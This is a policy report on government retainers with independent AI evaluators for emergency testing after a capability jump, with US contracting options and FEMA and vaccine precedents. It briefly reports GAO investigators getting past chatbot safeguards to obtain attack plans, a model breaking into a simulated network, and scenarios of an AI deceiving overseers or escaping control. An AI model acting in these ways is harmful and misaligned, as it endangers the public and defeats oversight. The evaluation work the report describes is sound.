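# Retaining independent evaluators and university groups for emergency assessment of AI

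## What a government would need to find out, and who could help

Governments test advanced AI systems to learn what the systems can do, how they behave and how well their safeguards hold. A structured test of this kind is an evaluation. Government institutes run some evaluations, and the companies that build the systems run many more. A few organisations outside both, called independent evaluators, specialise in this work. A retainer is a contract that a government signs with an independent evaluator before it has any work to give, so that the evaluator is on call on agreed terms. The government would call on the evaluator if there were a capability jump, a sudden and large rise in what AI systems can do, from either a new model or a new way of using an old one.

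The British government faced such a jump at the start of December 2026. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), its testing body, had spent five months building a simulated company network called Zero Energy and had predicted that no model released that year would defeat it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that the network had passed a security design review and that nobody had planted a route for an attacker. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra defeated it at the first attempt and in all 12 runs. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, while the median run took about 15 hours and cost $168. The model's predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in every run it finished, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

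Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to take legacy systems offline and to treat any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as outdated. Following this advice would be expensive, so ministers deciding whether to enforce it, say for hospitals or power companies, would want to know within days how far they can rely on the test result.

### The questions and the skills they call for

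A government would first need to check the test itself for faults. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* quotes the researchers as saying that a misconfiguration in this test gave the models more initial access to internal systems than intended, though no login credentials. The runs therefore measured what the models did once inside a network, but not whether they could have got in. No one defended the network during the runs. UK AISI plans a new version with two starting points, one outside the network and one inside.

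Finding such faults takes security engineers who can build a test environment and people who will read the record of a run step by step. A test that checks only whether an agent booked the right flight can miss a serious mistake the agent made along the way, as Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on AI agents, points out in the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026).

A different test by a different group is a stronger check than a second look at the same test. Irregular, a security company that evaluates AI models, ran its own cyber tests on GPT-6 Astra. One of them, FrontierCyber, tests whether models can find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra had a success rate of 63% on easy challenges and 39% on hard ones, compared with 14% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the top tier, Elite.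 These results support the claim of a jump, but they also show a limit that a perfect score on Zero Energy could not. They cover only the earlier of the two Astra models.

Evaluators need longer to establish how general the new ability is. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* reports that UK AISI regards its own result as "a floor, not a ceiling", partly because the models carried out original security research of a kind the institute had not seen before. Finding out how much more a model can do takes a separate skill called elicitation, in which evaluators vary the prompts, attach tools and use more computing power until the model performs at its best.

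Ministers would also ask whether the same gain appears in biology or chemistry, and answering that takes people who know those fields. Officials and practitioners told the Institute for Law and AI, a research group that studies how the US government could bring in AI experts during a crisis, that people with world-class knowledge of both AI and another such field are exceedingly rare. Specialists who each know only one of the two fields need longer to develop a common technical language than most crises last.

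To learn who else has the ability, evaluators can run the same test on other developers' models, as UK AISI intends to do with Zero Energy. There is reason to expect that some of those models have it. After an earlier evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the institute concluded that recent cyber gains were not confined to one family of models, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Tests will not uncover a stolen copy or an unreleased model in a foreign laboratory, so a government would have to rely on its intelligence services to find those.

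The remaining question is how much help a criminal could get from the public versions of the Astra models, because UK AISI tested them with their cyber safeguards switched off. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in the company's own set of attempts to get round those safeguards, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra therefore still fails to refuse about one request in twelve.

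Tests by outsiders have been less reassuring. In covert tests in spring 2026, investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, got past the safeguards of Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT. Each took them less than 12 hours, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*, and the investigators then assembled attack plans that they judged largely viable. The GAO acknowledged that it had run too few trials to reach statistical significance or compare the companies. This kind of testing needs red-teamers, who attack a system as a hostile user would.

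Other emergencies would require different skills. The Institute for Law and AI sorts the relevant skills into eight categories, including data forensics and hardware engineering, and matches them to seven hypothetical emergencies, such as a hidden backdoor in the power grid's defences or the theft of a model that is good at biological design. Model evaluation and red-teaming, which is what independent evaluators mainly offer, is the only category that appears in all seven.

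### The bodies that could answer

In the United States the task would fall first to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body. It was the US AI Safety Institute until 2025, and by late October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though most writing about it uses the older name. The Associated Press reported in November that it had no permanent leader, had stopped publishing its research, and received $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. It still works with companies. In October the AI company Scale published a benchmark of chemistry risks made through a partnership with the centre, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

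UK AISI, founded in 2023, is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and tests leading models before and after launch. Unlike UK AISI, the European Union's AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, enforces a law. Article 92 of the AI Act allows the Office to evaluate general-purpose models, and allows the Commission to appoint independent experts to do so on its behalf.

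Developers know their models best. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind employ hundreds of safety and security researchers who work with the systems every day, but the companies also have the most to lose if an assessment finds something alarming.

Independent evaluators tend to specialise. METR, an American non-profit, builds standard assessments of whether AI systems pose serious safety risks. Apollo Research looks for signs that a model deceives the people overseeing it. SecureBio's AI team develops ways to measure how much models could help someone misuse biology, and Irregular covers cyberattacks. A government that wanted to assess both a new model's hacking ability and its knowledge of viruses would probably have to call two organisations.

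University groups at Carnegie Mellon, MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and elsewhere study how models fail under attack and how they work internally. Federally funded research centres such as MITRE, which work for US agencies under long-term agreements, have more staff with security clearances and more experience working for officials than university groups do.

### Four ways of getting an evaluation made

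*Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, distinguishes four ways to develop AI tests, according to who writes them.

| Who makes the evaluation | Strengths | Weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| A government institute | Secure, independent of the companies, can use classified information | Expensive; does little to build up evaluators elsewhere |
| A government institute together with contracted experts | Specialist knowledge, easier oversight, can use classified information | Expensive; takes effort to coordinate |
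| Outside groups funded by grants from government or AI companies | More evaluators, more replication, room for experiment | Weaker quality control and public accountability |
| The developer | Deep expertise at low cost | Conflict of interest; weaker oversight |

Who should develop a test depends on the risk. For a test of whether a model can give detailed instructions for advanced biological weapons, Thurnherr and colleagues favour a government institute, since the work may need classified information and deep access to the model. For a test of cyber misuse that doesn't look inside the model, they favour government funding for several outside groups, and perhaps requiring companies to develop evaluations too. Where harm may be near and no adequate test exists, they put speed ahead of most other considerations and would choose whichever actor, or combination of actors, is quickest.

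Even the quickest route may be too slow. A well-funded government institute built Zero Energy itself, and that took five months. Unless AI tools shorten that work a great deal, no route will produce a test that complex in the days after a jump in capability. In that time, a retainer could supply people and the tests they have already made. It would resemble the joint route, but with the contract signed early and the emphasis on running tests. Making and running tests do overlap, as Thurnherr and colleagues point out, because getting the best out of a particular model often means adapting the method to that model, which requires much the same access as a full evaluation.

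### A gap described in 2024

Before the Astra models existed, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) examined in *AI Emergency Preparedness* how the US government would detect a threat from AI, report it to senior officials and respond. They considered three scenarios: an AI system escapes control after its developer lets it automate AI research, a foreign state steals a powerful model, and a publicly released model's protections against biological misuse fail.

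Wasil and colleagues found weaknesses at each stage. A developer that noticed a dangerous ability outside a formal safety test had no duty to tell the government. A junior official who heard of it might not know whom to alert, and a senior one might not see why it mattered. The British and American institutes could in principle catch the danger by testing, but it was "entirely voluntary" for companies to give them access to their most advanced internal models. The paper's ten recommendations included regular interviews with developers' staff, auditors stationed inside the companies, an emergency preparedness unit and regular drills, but not advance contracts with outside evaluators.

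President Trump has since revoked the executive order behind the reporting duties that Wasil and colleagues called a useful first step. The White House completed a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had still not released it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. That month Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact, and his administration has not explained how it will monitor them.

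Other things have improved since Wasil and colleagues wrote. Britain has an institute that can detect a jump in AI capabilities itself. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic now publicly support outside evaluation of their companies, which gives evaluators a market that barely existed in 2024. But access in the United States still depends on the companies' consent.

### The proposal and the doubts about it

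Under this proposal, governments would sign contracts with independent evaluators and university groups now and pay them to be ready. The Institute for Law and AI, for example, wants US agencies to keep experts on retainer so they can call on them quickly.

Supporters of retainers start with where the experts work. The Institute for Law and AI concludes from interviews and public information that most of the relevant skill lies outside government, though it counts only US citizens and calls its map a best guess. The conclusion fits the United States well but Britain less well, because British government staff built Zero Energy and found the jump. A retainer in Britain would more likely add breadth than basic competence.

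Cost is another argument for retaining outside experts. The best-paid researchers at leading AI companies earn seven or even eight figures a year, while federal salaries don't exceed six figures, so a government could hardly keep hundreds of them on its permanent staff. But keeping people on standby also costs money, and the saving depends on how well prepared they are in return for the fee.

The hardest argument to dispute for retaining evaluators in advance is that hiring and contracting are slow. Even the faster routes into US government service usually take three to six months, and a top-level security clearance can take more than a year. Large standing contracts also take a long time to set up. An agency that begins the paperwork on the day of the jump will not have its evaluators until long after ministers have made their decisions.

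However, an evaluator on retainer may still have no model to test. The Associated Press notes that companies can limit outside evaluators' access or do without them altogether. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) adds that developers usually grant access to non-public information through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the resulting assessments. Several of its authors work for evaluation organisations and have direct experience of such arrangements.

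Evaluators may also lack independence. An evaluator that relies on AI companies for steady business has a reason to keep them happy, and Thurnherr and colleagues warn that this could bias its findings in the companies' favour. A government that retained such a firm might be relying on one that also works for the developer being assessed.

There may also be too few evaluators to meet demand. Thurnherr and colleagues report that few people are proficient in making biosecurity evaluations, and the Institute for Law and AI expects organisations to resist lending staff during a crisis, when they most need those staff themselves. After a serious jump in AI capabilities, the developer, its competitors and several governments would probably all call on the same people in the same week.

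## How a government can contract for evaluators in advance

An evaluator that gets several requests in the same week will probably go first to a client that already has a contract with it. Signing early also means that the slowest step, choosing a supplier, is finished before an emergency. Under the ordinary US purchasing rules, that step can sometimes take up to two years, according to the Institute for Law and AI. The institute's November 2025 report describes several kinds of contract that could bring in outside experts faster, though an agency would have to sign most of them months before it needed the experts.

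The institute also considers hiring experts as temporary officials and proposes a national reserve corps, but contracts have some advantages over both. One of the main hiring schemes excludes people from for-profit companies, and another bars temporary experts from doing work that regular staff already do. Under a contract, the experts keep their jobs and salaries while their employer earns revenue. Contracts also need little or no new legislation.

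The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) governs how US agencies buy goods and services, and the government has been rewriting it since 2025. Nearly all agencies already use the new text through formal exceptions to the old one, according to the law firm Wiley in *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul*. The government began making the new text permanent in June 2026, with the first of three releases of proposed rules, according to the White House budget office (OMB 2026). Wiley expects further proposals through the rest of 2026 (*FAR and DFARS Overhaul*). An agency signing a retainer now would use the rewritten text, which the FAR Council publishes as *FAR Overhaul*. It should check the contract again when the final rules appear, because Wiley says the proposals go well beyond the text now in use.

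### The US instruments

The instruments differ in how much an agency must arrange before a crisis and how much work remains once the crisis starts.

| Instrument | What the agency needs beforehand | What remains to be done in the crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Urgency exception | Nothing | Find a supplier and negotiate a whole contract |
| Redirected contract | A contract whose terms allow new tasks | Reassign people who already work for the government |
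| Crisis clause | A contract that includes the clause | Invoke the clause |
| "Zero-hour" retainer | A signed retainer and completed security clearances | Call the experts, who may or may not be free |
| Indefinite-delivery contract | A base contract, which takes several months or more | Place a task order, which takes weeks and at worst one to two months |
| Other transaction agreement | An agreement, which can take longer to negotiate than an ordinary contract | Follow whatever procedure the agreement sets |

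An agency with no contract in place can still use the urgency exception. Agencies must normally let all qualified suppliers compete, but Part 6 of *FAR Overhaul* lets them limit the competition when the need is so urgent that the government would otherwise suffer serious injury. The contracting officer, who signs on the agency's behalf, can write the justification after the award if writing it first would cause unreasonable delay. The Institute for Law and AI adds that the agency doesn't have to advertise the contract and that a protest from a rival firm doesn't suspend the work.

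Under the exception, the agency must still ask as many suppliers as is practicable for offers, and a sizeable contract normally can't last longer than a year. The agency also can't use its own lack of planning to justify avoiding competition. A real capability jump would probably pass that test because the jump itself creates the urgency, but a rival evaluator could point out that the agency had years of warning.

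The exception also shortens only the choice of supplier. The two sides would still have to agree on price, secrecy, conflicts of interest and ownership of the results during the crisis. Staff without security clearances would wait months to get them.

Redirecting an existing contract avoids most of this. The contractors already work for the government, often with clearances and access to its computer systems. One expert told the Institute for Law and AI that many government contracts, especially those of the intelligence agencies, let the agency change the focus of the work if its mission demands it.

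But few existing contracts cover the right people. The institute's main example is Alliant 2, a contract that agencies across the government can use to buy services in AI and other emerging technologies. Its suppliers include IBM, and it seems to be aimed mainly at modernising agencies' computer systems. Engineers who do that work aren't much help in testing whether a model can break into a power company. The rules also require new competition for any change outside a contract's original scope.

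An agency can make this kind of redirection more dependable by including a crisis clause when it signs a contract that involves AI security experts. The clause lets the agency move those experts to emergency work. It costs little and needs no separate purchase. But the agency still gets only the experts it had a routine reason to employ, and the institute doesn't expect such clauses to cover every skill a crisis could require. They would work best in contracts that already pay for model testing.

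A government can keep experts on retainer and pay them only for the hours they work, which the Institute for Law and AI calls a "zero-hour" arrangement. As a precedent, the institute cites the Federal Emergency Management Agency's (FEMA) advance contracts for disaster supplies and services. For AI evaluation, the main benefit is that experts can get their clearances and badges before an emergency. Even a Secret clearance takes several months on average, and a top-level one takes at least six months.

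An evaluator on a zero-hour retainer earns nothing from it until the government calls, so it will fill its staff's time with other clients. When the government does call, the evaluator may have to choose between breaking a promise to a paying client and disappointing the government. The institute's retainer lets an agency call on people legally and quickly, but it doesn't reserve their time.

### Indefinite-delivery contracts

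An indefinite-delivery contract settles the terms of the work in advance and leaves the amount and the dates to later task orders. The agency states the minimum and maximum it will buy, the period in which it can place orders, and the general kind of work. It can sign with several evaluators, who then compete for each order. The table's estimate of weeks per order comes from experts the Institute for Law and AI interviewed.

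Part 16 of *FAR Overhaul* allows an agency to move much faster when ministers want an answer in days rather than weeks. An agency normally has to give every contract holder a fair opportunity to win an order. It can go straight to one of them if the need is so urgent that competition would cause unacceptable delay, or if only one can do the work. It must justify this in writing, but the contracting officer can approve orders of up to $900,000 without going to anyone more senior.

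The contract can also let the agency place orders orally, as long as the agency has a procedure for committing the money and confirms each order in writing. If an agency prepared all this beforehand, including a standard description of the work, it could in principle place an order on the day of the jump.

The agency should describe the work carefully, because each order must stay within the contract's scope, ordering period and price ceiling, according to the Defense Acquisition University's buying guide, *Contracting Cone*. A contract that covers only tests of chatbots might not cover tests of a group of cooperating agents. Since new evaluators keep appearing, the agency should also set dates on which more can join. Part 16 normally requires such dates for contracts with several holders when the ordering period is longer than five years.

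More seriously, a contract like this doesn't guarantee help. When several holders compete for an order, the rules let each one decide, as a business matter, whether to respond. An agency can remove a holder that fails to take part in competitions, but removing one won't produce a replacement that week. The Institute for Law and AI also warns that competition may be weak because a handful of companies dominate several of the relevant fields.

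An executive order of April 2026 also requires the head of an agency to approve most contracts and orders without a fixed price once they reach a certain value, which is $10 million for the Commerce Department and most other civilian agencies. Paying evaluators by the day counts as not having a fixed price. Contracts that support the response to an emergency are exempt, but it's unclear whether that would include a retainer signed before any emergency. Most retainers would be too small to need this approval.

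Under the current rules, an agency can also award a retainer without open competition through an exception that may suit evaluators better than the one for urgency. Part 6 allows an agency to choose a particular supplier to keep it available for a national emergency, or to maintain an essential research capability at a university, another non-profit institution or a federally funded research centre. A non-profit such as METR could qualify on the second ground if the agency could show that model evaluation is essential. The agency would still have to justify its choice in writing, and normally publish the justification within 14 days of the award, but it could do this before an emergency.

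### Other transaction agreements

Other transaction agreements fall outside the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR). Agencies can design them almost from scratch, share costs with the other party and sign with a consortium that includes companies, non-profits and universities. The US government used them widely to obtain new vaccines and tests during the COVID-19 pandemic.

Other transaction agreements are poorly suited to keeping evaluators on call. Congress created them mainly for research and prototypes, and the Institute for Law and AI thinks it unlikely that an agency could use one just to bring in experts. Inventing a new way to test AI agents might qualify, but running an existing test on a new model probably wouldn't. The Government Accountability Office has also found that these agreements can take longer to award than ordinary contracts because the two sides must negotiate every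 term.

The Institute for Law and AI says that only a handful of departments, including Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, have the authority to use them, and that Commerce, CAISI's parent department, does not. Commerce's lawyers should confirm this before the department rules the option out, since Congress grants the authority by statute and could grant it for one programme only. Even if Commerce had the authority, CAISI would need a research purpose to use it for evaluators.

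### What a contractor can't decide

US agencies can't hand "inherently governmental" functions to contractors. Part 7 of *FAR Overhaul* lists examples, including setting agency policy, conducting foreign relations and directing federal employees. A contracted evaluator could report that a model broke into a simulated company in every run and explain what that might mean for hospitals, but only an official could decide whether to order hospitals to take systems offline.

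Much of what a retained evaluator would do is close to inherently governmental work. The rules list several kinds of work that are usually acceptable but can become governmental depending on how the agency handles them, including analysing policy options and evaluating another contractor's performance. The second could matter if an agency asked one evaluator to check another's results. Whenever an agency submits or changes a description of the work, it must also state in writing that none of the work is inherently governmental. It should prepare this statement along with the retainer so that nobody has to draft it during the crisis.

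The Institute for Law and AI concludes that diagnosing failures and assessing capabilities probably aren't inherently governmental functions, but could come close enough to require extra supervision. White House guidance says that an agency in this position needs staff who can judge the contractor's work and propose alternatives, and a process, set up in advance, for reviewing the contractor's important judgements. Without these, officials might accept the contractor's recommendations without scrutiny, in effect letting the contractor decide.

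A retainer can't replace a government testing body, because an agency needs at least a few people who can read the record of a test run and challenge the evaluator's interpretation. The Zero Energy test, for example, was misconfigured. If an outside evaluator had run it for an agency with no specialists, officials might have had nobody to ask how much the fault changed the result.

Under the same rules, contract evaluators on a joint team can't give orders to federal staff, and federal staff can't treat the evaluators as their own employees unless Congress has allowed the agency to sign personal services contracts. Each group therefore needs its own leader, and the two leaders need to agree on how to divide the work.

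### What a retainer should specify

A useful retainer would combine the legal speed of an indefinite-delivery contract with payment for staying ready. It should first specify who can call the evaluator and on what evidence. Requiring a formal declaration of emergency would be too strict, because a jump in capabilities may first appear as a surprising test result that could be a mistake. An agency could instead use forecasts like UK AISI's about Zero Energy. It would list what it expects models to be unable to do for the next year, and could call the evaluator if a model did any of those things. Officials would still need discretion to call about a jump nobody had forecast. A yearly limit on call-outs would let the evaluator price the commitment.

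The contract should set response times in stages. For example, a senior evaluator could join a call within four hours, an agreed number of people could start work within two days, and a first written report could follow three days after the team gets access to the model. Counting the report deadline from access is fair to the evaluator, which can't make a developer open its systems. The earlier deadlines shouldn't depend on access, because the team can use the wait to check the government's own results and prepare its tests.

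The contract should name the people who will respond in an emergency, and a deputy for each. Otherwise an organization could win the retainer because of its best researchers and then send whoever is free. Clearance applications should start on the day of signing. The contract should also name every agency that might use the team, because the Institute for Law and AI found that people who move between agencies can wait weeks or months for the new agency to accept an existing clearance. Some good evaluators aren't US citizens and generally can't get clearances, so the contract should set aside unclassified work for them, such as running a public model through a published test.

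The standby fee should pay for specific things, such as drills, up-to-date tests and a promise to put the government ahead of other clients. The agency could pay it as a fixed price and hold some back if the evaluator fails an unannounced drill. This fits easily within an indefinite-delivery contract, in which the agency guarantees each evaluator a minimum amount of work and orders a year of readiness on signing. Part 16 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation allows the agency to place an order without competition to meet a guaranteed minimum, so several evaluators could each receive a fee.

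Conflict-of-interest terms matter more in a contract than in a temporary government appointment. Federal criminal law bars government employees, including temporary ones, from taking a substantial part in a matter that would directly affect their own finances. According to the Institute for Law and AI, such rules generally don't apply to independent contractors. A researcher who owns shares in an AI company might therefore need a waiver to assess its model as a temporary official, but not as a contractor.

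The FAR has separate rules on organisational conflicts of interest. When Fox Rothschild's *Revolutionary FAR Overhaul* was published, the rewrite had not moved these rules to their planned new place, and the FAR Council had promised a policy later. A government shouldn't wait for that policy before covering conflicts in its retainers. A retainer should require the evaluator to keep a current list of the AI developers that pay it and of its staff who hold shares in them. It should also name a replacement in case the evaluator has a conflict with the developer being assessed. A government that discovers a conflict only once an emergency has begun will have to accept a compromised assessment or wait while it finds another evaluator.

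The contract should give the government ownership of the report and the records of the runs, while the evaluator keeps the tests and methods it brought. Few evaluators would bring their best tests if they had to give them up. The developer should have a short time to correct factual errors but no power to block the findings.

The contract should also set a date for publishing the evaluators' findings, perhaps 60 days after they report, unless a named official explains in writing why publication would endanger security. Evaluators depend on their reputations, and a fixed date would protect them from officials who would rather withhold an awkward result. The test questions should usually stay secret, because developers might otherwise train models on them, deliberately or by accident.

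### An illustrative cost comparison

The annual cost of a retainer is the standby fee plus the expected cost of using it:

annual cost = standby fee + (expected call-outs per year × person-days per call-out × day rate)

Suppose, for illustration, that an evaluator charges $300,000 a year to keep a team of five ready, plus $3,000 per person per day when called out. If the government expects one call-out every two years, each taking five people ten days (50 person-days), the expected annual cost is $300,000 + (0.5 × 50 × $3,000) = $375,000.

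Suppose the government signs nothing in advance. During the crisis, it pays $5,000 per person per day because other clients want the same people, and it takes three weeks longer to get a team working. A zero-hour retainer has the lower day rate and no retainer fee, but its start date depends on whether anyone is free.

| | Retainer with standby fee | Zero-hour retainer | Contract negotiated in the crisis |
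|---|---|---|---|
| Standby fee per year | $300,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Day rate per person | $3,000 | $3,000 | $5,000 |
| Expected cost per year | $375,000 | $75,000 | $125,000 |
| Team starts work | Day 2 | Day 2 if staff are free | Day 23 |

On these figures, the retainer costs $250,000 a year more than waiting until a crisis to hire evaluators. Its lower day rate would make up for this only if there were three call-outs a year, six times as many as the government expects. The case for the retainer therefore depends on the time it saves. With one emergency every two years, the government pays an extra $500,000 per emergency to start 21 days sooner, or about $24,000 a day. That's probably a good price if ministers are deciding whether to make hospitals or power companies shut down old systems.

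The cost of each day gained depends on how quickly the developer provides access to the model. If the developer delayed access by three weeks in half of all emergencies, the retainer would save no time in those cases, and the cost of each day gained would double to about $48,000.

A standby fee of a realistic size buys practice and first claim on people who spend most of the year working for someone else. At $3,000 a day, $300,000 pays for 100 person-days a year, or 20 for each of the five team members, which is enough for regular drills and some work on the tests. Keeping all five idle for a working year of 220 days would cost $3.3 million.

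### Contracts that governments have signed

In February 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, chose Scale AI as the first outside evaluator authorised to assess models on its behalf, according to FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation*. The two would jointly design tests in areas such as mathematics, reasoning and coding, and Scale would run them for developers of any size that wanted them. Each developer could decide whether to share its results with government institutes. In its announcement, Scale AI argued that without such testing, governments would have to build their own facilities, which would be expensive and probably couldn't keep up with demand.

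This arrangement increases routine testing but gives the government little control in an emergency. The developer decides whether to take the test and whether officials see the result. Neither Scale's announcement nor FedScoop's report mentions a duty on Scale to respond at short notice or a fee for keeping staff available.

The partnership could still make an emergency contract easier to set up, since the two sides have worked together and know each other's tests. It was still producing results in October 2026, when Scale published its chemistry benchmark. But Scale's main business is supplying AI training data, so a retainer with the company would need strict conflict-of-interest rules.

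FedScoop also mentions that the Defense Department gave Scale a one-year contract in 2024 to work out how to test large language models. That contract paid for a testing method, which is useful in a crisis only if someone is available to apply it.

The European Commission is in a stronger position than an American agency, because Article 92 of the AI Act gives it a legal basis for the evaluation itself. But its power to appoint independent experts doesn't oblige any of them to be available, and it would still have to agree terms with them.

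The EU's AI Office has also put technical assistance out to tender, and UK AISI has contracts with outside organisations. Neither body could count on a quick response in an emergency unless its contracts set a response time and paid the contractor to keep staff available.

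## What reserved capacity has delivered in other emergencies

Even a supplier with a deadline and a standby fee can fail to deliver when needed. No government appears to have called out an AI evaluator under a paid retainer yet, so the best evidence comes from other fields. US disaster agencies sign contracts for food and debris removal before hurricanes, and the US health department paid to reserve vaccine factories during the Covid-19 pandemic. Companies keep cyber investigators on call. Nuclear regulators instead give expert organisations steady work.

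### Disaster supplies and services

After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, Congress required FEMA to sign contracts for goods and services before disasters happen. Most of these are indefinite-delivery contracts, which in their standard form include no standby fee.

Hurricanes Harvey, Irma and Maria and the California wildfires severely tested advance contracts in 2017. By the end of May 2018, FEMA and the Army Corps of Engineers had committed about $4.5 billion through these contracts, or 56% of their contract spending on those disasters, according to GAO's *2017 Disaster Contracting* (2018).

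Spending totals don't show how much time FEMA's advance contracts saved, but other evidence suggests that they helped. FEMA wanted the contracts to reduce urgent buying without competition. From 2016 to 2020 it committed only about $260 million to urgent contracts for hurricanes and other disasters, according to the news site HSToday, compared with $2.8 billion through advance contracts for the 2017 disasters alone. GAO's *Disaster Contracting* (2026) draws on interviews with officials from 16 state, local and tribal governments. Six of the governments had signed their own advance contracts for debris removal, and officials named speed as a benefit.

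FEMA had contracts for meals that met specific nutritional standards, but the suppliers had reached their capacity after Hurricane Harvey. When Hurricane Maria followed, FEMA had to hold a new competition with looser standards. Two of the same suppliers won contracts in it, at different prices from those they had already agreed. An evaluator could likewise say its retained team was full and then offer staff at a crisis rate, unless its contract ruled this out.

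The contracts for tarps, which people use to cover damaged roofs, had a different problem. In 2014 FEMA signed with three small businesses and added a term requiring suppliers to deliver up to 150,000 tarps within 96 hours of an order. But FEMA didn't expect the businesses to store tarps for it, so it didn't hold them to the deadline. In 2017 it signed new contracts, saying the existing suppliers had no capacity left. One of those suppliers then took orders anyway, and neither of the new contract holders delivered the tarps.

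FEMA was responsible for much of the trouble. Its contracting strategy dated from 2007 and gave officials no direction on whether to try advance contracts first. FEMA had extended or re-signed at least 10 of the 72 advance contracts it used in 2017 because it had no replacements ready. Its contract for telephone and internet services at disaster sites expired in June 2014, and FEMA did not replace it until January 2015. By 2018 officials could no longer explain the gap, because staff had left and the records were poor. Eight of FEMA's ten regional offices had only one permanent full-time contracting official, according to GAO's *Contracting for Disaster Response and Recovery* (2019).

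The Army Corps had a narrower programme and fewer problems. It held advance contracts only for debris removal, temporary roofs and temporary power. GAO found no planning or management problems in the four contracts it reviewed. That is a small sample, but it suggests that an agency new to retainers should begin with a few kinds of evaluation it is sure to need.

FEMA has since written a new strategy and updated its guidance, but it still struggles to check its contractors' work. GAO reviewed 15 contracts from three recent disasters for *Disaster Contracting* (2025) and found that FEMA didn't always record whether a contractor had finished on time, and that some of its staff assessed contractors without the required certification.

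Better management could not have solved the supply shortages of the Covid-19 pandemic. By the end of May 2020, FEMA had committed about $1.6 billion to Covid-19 contracts, 86% of it for goods such as masks and gowns, according to GAO. Later that year, GAO found that shortages persisted because American factories made too little and other countries wanted the same goods. Federal agencies bought from whoever had supplies, and they awarded more than half of an early $17.8 billion in contracts without competition, according to Law360's *GAO Says Most Of $17.8B In COVID-19 Deals Not Competitive* (2020). GAO also reported that agencies signed about five times as many contracts with suppliers new to federal work as in earlier years.

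An AI agency should probably expect less from its retainers than FEMA got. Disasters happen every year, which gives suppliers regular orders. A debris firm can hire more trucks and drivers, but an evaluator can't quickly hire people who understand a model that came out last week. A debris firm can also see what it has to clear, while an evaluator often needs the developer's help to see what it is assessing. Evaluation is easier in one respect, because tests can be copied without manufacturing and cost almost nothing to store, but they go out of date much faster than physical supplies such as tarps.

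### Reserved vaccine factories

In 2012 the US health department set up three centres to make vaccines in a pandemic, including the Bayview plant in Baltimore, run by the drug manufacturer Emergent BioSolutions. In May 2020 the department placed an order with Emergent that eventually came to $651 million. Of this, $542 million reserved space and equipment at three Emergent sites until the end of 2021, at about $27 million a month, according to the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis' *Preliminary Findings from Investigation into Emergent BioSolutions, Inc* (2021). Staff of the Democratic majority on this House subcommittee wrote its reports, which criticise a Trump administration contract, but they drew on company emails, inspection records and briefings that both parties' staff attended.

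In return for the fee, Emergent had to keep its buildings, equipment and staff ready to manufacture to federal quality standards. Emergent set the fee by estimating how many batches it could make and what each would cost. If the government used the space, the fee counted towards the cost of the batches. If it didn't, that month's capacity lapsed and Emergent still received the fee. Emergent's chief financial officer told investors that the reservation itself cost the company very little.

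The plant wasn't ready. It had spent more than eight years mainly on research and development, and Emergent later admitted that the vaccine work was the first time it had run at full capacity. In April 2020, before the order, the health department's biomedical agency found that the plant didn't meet manufacturing standards, and Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspectors found that workers hadn't been trained for their particular tasks, according to the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis' *The Coronavirus Vaccine Manufacturing Failures of Emergent BioSolutions* (2022). In June the FDA told Emergent that it didn't consider the company ready for commercial production. Six weeks later the government agreed to pay another $30 million to reserve more space.

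Emergent had to expand its workforce quickly, and most of its temporary employees had little or no experience in pharmaceuticals. The same plant made vaccines for both Johnson & Johnson and AstraZeneca. Bacteria and other microbes spoiled several batches in late 2020. In March 2021 Johnson & Johnson found material from AstraZeneca's vaccine in one batch of its own. The government stopped production in April and let it resume in July.

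| What happened to the doses | Number |
|---|---|
| Destroyed because of quality failures, late 2020 and early 2021 | about 240 million |
| Expired while in quarantine | about 60 million |
| Rejected after production resumed, by May 2022 | about 90 million |
| Rejected in a later announcement, August 2022 | about 135 million |
| Total lost | about 525 million |
| Released by the FDA | about 180 million |

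The figures for the later rejections come from the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis' *Chairs Clyburn, Maloney Reveal that Quality Failures by Emergent BioSolutions...* (2022). By these figures, about one dose in four was usable. The fee secured some vaccine, but the government had paid for a plant that could meet quality standards from the start.

The department also found it hard to stop paying. It withheld part of the monthly fee once it learned of the contamination, and ended the contract in November 2021, by which time Emergent had received $330 million. It could have terminated the contract for default, but agreed to end it for the government's convenience to avoid a long and costly legal fight.

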